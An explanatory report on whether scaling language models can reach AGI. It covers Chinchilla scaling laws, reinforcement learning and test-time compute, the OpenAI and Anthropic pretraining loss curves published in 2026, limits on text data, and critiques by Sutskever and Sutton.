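# Routes to AGI beyond scaling: self-play, continual learning, world models, and estimates of how many breakthroughs remain

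## What is scaling, and what would it mean to go beyond it?

Scaling means improving an AI system by using a larger network, more data and more computation. It has been the main method behind large language models, the programs that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Several of the companies that build these models aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Since late 2024, a number of prominent researchers have argued that scaling is becoming less effective, or that no amount of it can produce AGI. The alternatives they propose most often are self-play, continual learning and world models. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people use "scaling" to mean at least three ways of using computation.

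### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The first step in building one is pretraining. The developer runs the network over a very large collection of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning, since these all help it predict the next token.

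The pretraining loss is the average error of a model's predictions over a body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 1.94 equals a perplexity of about 7, which is the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor. This is equivalent to training a predictor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

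After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. The experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) follow the usual pattern. The model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a verifier scores each one by checking whether its answer is right. Training then makes the solutions that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Developers need a way to check the answer, but they don't have to write out a solution themselves. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and behave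 as helpful and honest assistants.

After that the developer releases the model, and its weights normally stay fixed. The model can still adapt to information in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. If a user pastes in the rules of an unfamiliar card game, the model can play sensibly, but the next user's conversation starts from the same weights. Much of the adaptability of current AI agents comes from software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness, which assembles prompts, calls external tools, keeps track of state and runs the model in a loop until the task is complete.

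### The Chinchilla law

A large training run is too expensive to repeat, so developers want to know the result in advance. They use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small runs that predict the loss of a big one. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. It carries the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

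L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the finite training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the parameters always reduces A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling the data always reduces B/D^β by about 18%.

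Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, and adding the floor gives a loss of about 1.94. Suppose a developer has ten times the computation. The computation needed for training grows roughly with N times D, so an even split multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The larger model would have 221 billion parameters, train on 4.4 trillion tokens, and have a predicted loss of about 1.86. Another tenfold increase in computation would lower the predicted loss to 1.81 and require 14 trillion tokens.

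Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure and found that the formula, with its published constants, fitted them badly. One cause was rounding, since writing 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla team has confirmed. Here are the three sets of constants and the losses calculated from each.

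| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Loss for Chinchilla | With 10× computation | With 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed by Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 |
| The same fit before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.89 |

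Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, still holds after the correction. The refit is more consistent with it than their own published constants are, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms it. The floor on loss is less certain. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor according to the published constants but only 0.16 above it according to the refit, which leaves about a third less for further pretraining to gain on that kind of text.

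On any of the three sets, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the remaining gap, so the gains shrink in absolute size. The formula doesn't predict a point where the gains stop, but it also doesn't guarantee that the trend holds far outside the fitted range, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large-scale runs to test it on.

The formula also doesn't predict how useful a model will be. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and far less training text. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a standard collection, and it averaged 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60%. Lower loss therefore went with better answers overall, but Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.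 If loss drops from 1.94 to 1.86, a developer still cannot tell whether the new model will be able to repair a program or plan an experiment. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, since they depend on the test text and on how each model divides it into tokens.

### Computation after pretraining

People also use "scaling" to mean more reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI made the case for it in September 2024 with o1, a model trained by RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The newsletter article *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* describes o1 as based on GPT-4o, so a larger pretraining run does not explain the jump. Pretraining loss does not capture such gains because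 it is measured before RL begins.

Companies then quickly increased the computation they used for this stage. According to Khatri and colleagues, o3 used more than ten times as much RL computation as its predecessor, o1. But the increase started from a low base. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, RL took only 3.75% as much computation as pretraining.

Returns to RL seem to follow a different curve from returns to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of computation and got an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. Their best recipe levelled off at about 61% on unseen problems of the same kind. That ceiling is specific to one model and one set of problems. A more precise number format in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model raised it too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that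 the curve usually flattens only beyond the reach of most training budgets, which is why several teams now fit a simpler law in which each doubling of computation adds a constant amount to performance. Such fits predicted results at twice the computation well in mathematics and less well in coding and planning, but doubling is a short extrapolation. The published evidence supports a ceiling for any given setup, but it does not show where the ceiling is for the leading companies.

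The third sense is test-time scaling, which means using more computation when answering. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it as extra, controllable computation while the weights stay frozen, through longer reasoning, more attempts or more checking. On the same mathematics exam, o1's score rose from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 informatics olympiad under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The contest's judging picked out the successes among those submissions, but many real tasks have no such judge. A developer pays for pretraining and RL once per model, but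 pays for test-time computation with every question.

Because "scaling" refers to three quantities, the claim that it has stalled can be true of one and false of another in the same year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that by OpenAI's own figures, its pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, before falling sharply in 2026. Yet capabilities improved faster during part of that flat period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models and heavier RL arrived, which suggests a connection but does not separate the effect of RL from that of test-time computation.

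### What lies beyond scaling

Researchers who want to go beyond scaling may mean any of three changes. The first is a new training signal. Pretraining depends on human-written text, and RL depends on a stock of problems whose answers a verifier can check. In self-play, a system generates its own opponents or problems and learns from the results. A chess program, for example, can improve by playing against copies of itself.

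Another route beyond scaling is continual learning, which means learning from new experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities. Human employees do this every week, but a model with fixed weights can use new experience only through its prompt and any notes saved by the software running it.

Others want a new kind of model called a world model, which learns to predict how a situation will change, usually given an action. A system can use it to plan by predicting the results of possible actions before choosing one. For example, a robot with a good world model could predict that pushing a cup would tip it over.

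All of these routes still need computation. Self-play can use enormous amounts of it, and because self-play is a form of RL, some researchers may count it as scaling and others as an alternative. The main dispute is whether companies can reach AGI by scaling up the present recipe or must first change some part of it.

### What counts as AGI, and as a breakthrough

That dispute has no single answer, because authors set the bar for AGI in different places. OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that skill at any particular task is poor evidence of it, since a developer can buy skill with enough practice data. On this second view AGI is a system that picks up unfamiliar tasks about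 as efficiently as a person. (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to score systems ability by ability instead.)

A developer might use RL on vast numbers of practice tasks to train a model in most of the economy's occupations, then freeze its weights. The model would meet the charter's definition of AGI if it outperformed the people who do those jobs, but it would fail Chollet's if it needed another vast round of practice to learn a newly invented job. Two forecasters who agree on the technical facts could therefore give dates many years apart, because one is waiting only for more practice tasks and the other for a method that learns from far fewer examples. Much economically valuable work is physical, so someone who reads the charter strictly would also wait for capable robots.

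"Breakthrough" is an even looser term. A reasonable definition is a new idea that existing methods would not reach through more computation or routine engineering, but there is no agreed unit for counting such ideas. The closest thing to a measurement comes from research on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. Measured this way, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was equivalent to almost two years of progress, or nearly eight times as much computation at the average rate. The Chinchilla law was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress, or two to four times as much computation. Epoch AI cautions that its method cannot reliably estimate the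 contribution of individual innovations.

Using such compute equivalents to count breakthroughs has a deeper problem. If more compute could have produced the same result, the idea only improved efficiency, and on the strict definition it was not a breakthrough. The Chinchilla law, which mostly told developers how to divide a compute budget, therefore does not qualify. o1 is harder to classify because reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning both existed before 2024. One forecaster can call their combination routine engineering, while another calls it the most important new idea in years. The first might then say that no breakthroughs remain before AGI, and the second that two more like o1 do, even if both expect exactly the same research.

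## Is pretraining slowing down?

People who say that pretraining is slowing down may mean that developers have stopped increasing the computation used in each training run, that loss has stopped falling, that lower loss no longer makes models more useful, or that text is running out. One of these can be true while the others are false. For example, better training methods could lower a model's loss even if training runs stopped growing.

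### The plateau reports, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The idea that pretraining was slowing down spread in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who later spoke of a new "age of research", told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. None of these reports contained loss figures.

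OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that many users found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had for GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much as the one before.

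Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to improvements in post-training, the stage after pretraining. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The reasoning methods of late 2024 made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an older model with $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving differs between benchmarks.

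OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time than the company had, while Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000. The company also needed chips to serve its customers and test new methods.

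These estimates cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The smaller final run is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had stopped believing more computation would improve its models.

### Did training runs start growing again?

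Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, companies could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months, but this would add little to the total only while post-training was a small part of it. Once it became a large part, tripling it would take nearly as much extra computation as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5, though it warned that a shortage of good text or of RL tasks could prevent this. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 operations before 2027.

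Both forecasts look accurate so far. Our World in Data, which publishes charts from Epoch AI's database, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI that September, has the highest training computation estimate of any model in the database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25, so OpenAI's largest known training run grew roughly 45-fold in three and a half years, or about threefold a year. That is slower than the average for notable models since 2010, about 4.3-fold a year. The growth was also uneven, since most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation.

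Outsiders have to estimate nearly all these figures, and about half the notable models in the database have no estimate. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Kaplan repeated the statement in his article on loss. Both men said that outsiders had tended to overestimate training compute, which is a reason to distrust the estimates that do exist.

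It is unclear which models the statement covers. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took it to cover Anthropic's frontier models in general, and noted a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training computation, replied there that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could be above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov's reading fits the wording better, because a company that releases many small and medium models can truthfully say "most" however much computation its largest ones used. But Nesov did lower his earlier estimate of about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series because of the disclosure. Anthropic evidently kept up with OpenAI for much of 2026 using less computation per model than informed outsiders had thought necessary.

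### The companies' own loss curves

Until late 2026 the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret, because competitors could use them to judge a company's progress. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs while arguing over how to slow AI development. Pachocki proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan answered that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Both chief scientists were therefore arguing for a policy position, and Kaplan had a reason to choose cases where loss is misleading.

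OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

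overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists later values: 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. As perplexities, the last three are 2.47, 2.14 and 2.08, so the newest model is close to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

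OpenAI scaled pretraining very little during the flat stretch, so it is weak evidence for the plateau reports. When OpenAI did train a much larger model, GPT-4.5, the loss dropped to 0.876. It then returned to smaller models, and the loss rose again. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing renewed gains from GPT-5.3 onwards, with GPT-5.5 about level with GPT-4.5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

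Some of the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured loss. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that packs more text into each token raises the loss even if the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If it doesn't, the chart understates the progress between those two models, but a tokenizer change in 2024 cannot explain a sharp fall in 2026.

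The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more serious doubt. OpenAI used a small test set made up of code, and recent models train on more code, so they may have improved at code much more than at text in general. Raschka likewise expects some pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) offers a partial test of Ord's objection. It measures how well 19 models with public weights predict web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that predicted one kind of text well also tended to predict the others well. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than the developers of those 19 models did.

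Anthropic's curve starts at a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.295 in February 2024, and three successive Sonnet models, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. In 2026 the loss was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April, 0.243 for Opus 5.5 in September and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale. Three unreleased models had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

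The sharp steepening in 2026 that 机器之心 describes depends on the unreleased models. Among released models, loss fell by 0.034 in the 15 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.042 in the more than two years from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, so the decline did not accelerate. The unreleased models improved by 0.013 in about three months, which is much faster, but that trend rests on only three points. A steady fall is still notable because scaling laws predict shrinking gains from each further increase in computation.

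Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the figures of 0.237 and 0.761 do not show that Claude predicts text three times as well as GPT. If a token averages four characters, for example, a loss of 0.9 per token is the same as 0.225 per character. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable. Even the shapes must be compared with care, because a developer can shift the final loss by changing how quickly it shrinks the weight adjustments towards the end of training. Kaplan points out that such changes need not affect the finished model after reinforcement learning.

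### Does lower loss still bring useful ability?

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports the following values, and Faisal also reports those for the older models.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on the company's own scale | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
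| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores range from 127 to 149. The three Sonnets also have the same loss, and their scores differ by more than ten points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because later training can add a great deal.

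GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run still produced a better model. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5 than o3 is, because o3 had heavy reinforcement learning for reasoning and the other two did not. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Reinforcement learning on a base like GPT-4o's raised the score by 22 points and cost far less, which explains why GPT-4.5 disappointed people and why OpenAI changed course.

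Ivanov tried to separate the two effects by predicting the index score of each of the 19 public models from its loss and release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall. About half the progress (35% to 75%, given the margin of error) would therefore have continued with loss held fixed, and the rest accompanied falling loss. The release date stands in for everything that changed over 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies.

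Records since February 2026 suggest that loss and the capability index are loosely connected. METR's analysts observed that when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, the capability index did not speed up to match. The index had already sped up once without a faster fall in loss. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both changes, and that Anthropic just reached that scale later.

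Pachocki nonetheless expects lower loss to bring major new abilities. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The mathematical results are real, but the model was also trained with reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much the lower loss contributed. The forecast is also hard to test because he didn't name the abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the chart.

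### How much comes from better methods?

If Anthropic reached the frontier with less than 10^26 operations in some runs, most of the improvement since GPT-4 must have come from something other than larger runs. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning.

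The best-known recent estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which found that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year. Most benchmarks are too easy for new models or too hard for old ones, so no single test covers a long period. The paper instead gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the two along an S-shaped curve. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, this method can place them all on one scale. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.) The paper then compares the models' abilities with the computation used to train them.

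At that rate, the requirement halves about every four and a half months. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was a halving every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the older one used loss, while the newer one used benchmark scores, which include the gains from reinforcement learning.

The sixfold figure could be too low or too high. It depends on outside estimates of training computation, which Anthropic calls too high for its own models. If researchers overestimate computation more for the newest models, they credit too much of the improvement to computation and too little to methods, and the true rate is higher. Counting only the final training run biases the figure upward. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a small one, which then looks very efficient because the count leaves out the large model's computation. Companies also collect practice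 problems that resemble popular benchmarks, which raises scores without improving a model as much at other work.

The rate may also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a network design might save 10% of the computation in a run of 10^20 operations and 75% in a run of 10^25. If many improvements are like this, some of the gains that researchers credit to better methods were possible only because runs had grown, and such gains would stop if runs stopped growing. Kaplan's idea of staying at the frontier below 10^26 operations assumes that this effect is small at the scale companies have already reached.

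Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fall in its loss during 2026 came from larger runs and how much from better methods. To help separate the two, Raschka asks for the same chart with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Nesov guesses that new methods arriving in 2026 helped about as much as tripling the computation. A company can also lower its loss by training an existing network for longer, which Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

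### Limits on text and on time

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are usable for training, and they expected developers to use up all of it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate allows for using the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on the same amount of new text.

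By a rough calculation, the largest training runs will use all 300 trillion tokens around 2029 if their compute keeps growing three- to fourfold a year. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would then use about 56 trillion tokens. Using all 300 trillion would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations, 29 times as many.

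Many newer designs activate only part of the network for each token, and they need more text. Nesov assumes about 60 tokens per active parameter for these designs. GPT-6 Astra would then have used nearly 100 trillion tokens, and training would reach the limit of available text in 2028. That date is very uncertain because Villalobos and colleagues estimated the available text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. Computation rises with the square of the amount of text, so this tenfold range becomes a hundredfold range in the size of the largest run the text could support.

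Developers can get round this limit by having models write new text, or by training on images, video and private data. They can also rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers instead of finished text. The shortage then becomes one of problems and the software environments in which models attempt them, since someone has to build both. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of such environments, and Kaplan warns that a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model bad behaviour. Machine-written text works well where a program can check it, as with code and mathematics. It is less clear how much it adds on subjects where only human writing records the facts.

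Developers could also get more computation by letting each run go on for longer, but that gain is small. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. Extending this to a year would bring about four times as much computation, and only once. A long run also goes out of date. Suppose a developer fixes its chips and methods when it starts, and that progress multiplies what a day of training is worth by e^g each year. A run that starts at time S and must end at time T is then worth

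(T − S) × e^(gS)

For a fixed end date, starting a training run later allows better methods but leaves fewer days to train. The best length for the run is 1/g years, where g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which methods improve each year. If methods improve sixfold a year, g is 1.79 and the best length is under seven months. If they improve 2.8-fold, it is about eleven and a half months. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI made this argument in 2022, assuming slower progress, and put the maximum length at 14 to 15 months.

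A company can avoid part of the problem by changing its data and training methods midway, or by training a finished model further, but it can't easily change the network's basic design without starting again. Further growth in computation must therefore come mainly from more and better chips, which companies are buying on an enormous scale.

### Verdicts on the four claims

The computation used per pretraining run is still growing. It grew slowly from 2023 to 2025, when chips were scarce and reinforcement learning was a better use of them, and then, by outside estimates, rose to a record in 2026. This growth is no longer a reliable sign of which company leads, because Anthropic got close to or passed OpenAI with many runs that were smaller than people thought.

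Pretraining loss is still falling. It barely fell for OpenAI's main models for about three years, which is why the 2024 reports of a slowdown seemed plausible. OpenAI's models improved sharply in 2026, and results from public models make it unlikely that this improvement is mostly a product of OpenAI's test set. It is unclear whether loss will keep falling as fast, since less than a year of data supports the new trend.

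Models with lower pretraining loss are still more capable, though the evidence for this is weaker because companies rarely change pretraining alone. GPT-4.5 outperformed GPT-4o without any reasoning training, and the public models show the same pattern. However, loss has become a poor measure of a finished model, and for a time a dollar spent on pretraining improved models less than a dollar spent on reinforcement learning.

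The limited supply of text has not yet stopped any company from scaling up pretraining. Under mid-range assumptions, the largest training runs will use up public human writing in 2028 or 2029, so companies planning their next two generations of models already have to find substitutes. They have good substitutes in code and mathematics, but nobody has yet published a convincing test of how well substitutes work in other domains.

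## Why do some researchers think scaling will not be enough?

Most well-known critics of scaling accept that larger models will keep getting better, but argue that the improvement will stop short of AGI because current training methods leave something out. Ilya Sutskever thinks what is missing is the ability to generalise, and Richard Sutton thinks it is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Toby Ord points to how little information a model gets from each round of reinforcement learning (RL), while Yann LeCun wants new architectures that do not depend on language.

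### Generalisation

Sutskever made his case in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He began by noting that models did very well on hard tests, but their effect on the economy lagged far behind, and they made mistakes that no comparably skilled person would make. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user pointed out the second.

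To explain this, Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student's success shows general talent. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, since companies collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations. He also suspects that companies choose RL tasks with public benchmarks in mind, which would help explain the mismatch.

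Sutskever argues that people become competent in a new field after little practice and can apply much of what they learn to other work, while models need far more practice and can apply less of it elsewhere. In his view, scaling gives a model more practice but does not change how much it learns from each example, so it produces systems that are strong where developers supplied practice and unreliable elsewhere. His target is a system that can learn any job, like a very bright 15-year-old, but need not know every job at the start. This is close to Chollet's standard for AGI.

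Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning than current AI models do. This is plausible but not certain, because mathematics may draw on older abilities that evolution shaped, such as spatial reasoning.

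Sutskever thinks part of the human advantage is a good value function, a learned estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest form of RL, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a good value function could signal after a thousand steps that an approach to a proof was hopeless, and the model could learn not to try it again. Sutskever says teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours because they can sense how badly they are driving without a teacher telling them.

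However, he does not think a value function would be enough. He thinks it makes RL more efficient, but that developers could eventually get the same results without one. He said he had ideas about what does explain human generalisation but would not describe them, for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot assess them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue them.

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he thinks another age of research has now begun, with much bigger computers. He says a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. He expects the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out", although companies could still earn enormous revenues from it.

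The best reply is that breadth can make up for poor generalisation. Patel suggested in the interview that pretraining alone gives a model its 10,000 hours of practice in every subject at once. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026), he doubts that models have become much better in the last few years at learning from each example, and credits much of their progress to wider and better data. This argument accepts Sutskever's premise but weakens his conclusion. If developers can supply practice for nearly every kind of work, models could still meet the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI, though not Chollet's.

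### Learning from people or from the world

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led RL research at Google DeepMind, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that further progress needs data from a system's own experience, which gets better as the system does. They say a system can become competent at many things by imitating people, but existing human data cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. They add that the best models have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve them.

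The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes agents that would act and learn over months or years. Their rewards would come from measurable effects, such as a user's resting heart rate or test results, and not only from a person's opinion of the agents' answers.

Sutton took a harder line in a September 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He does not count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction does not influence which token arrives. Without a goal, he argues, a response cannot be right or wrong, only more or less like what a person would have written. A released model also does not change when the world reacts in a way it did not predict. Sutton concludes that language models are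 the wrong starting point for AGI and that more stages of training will not fix them.

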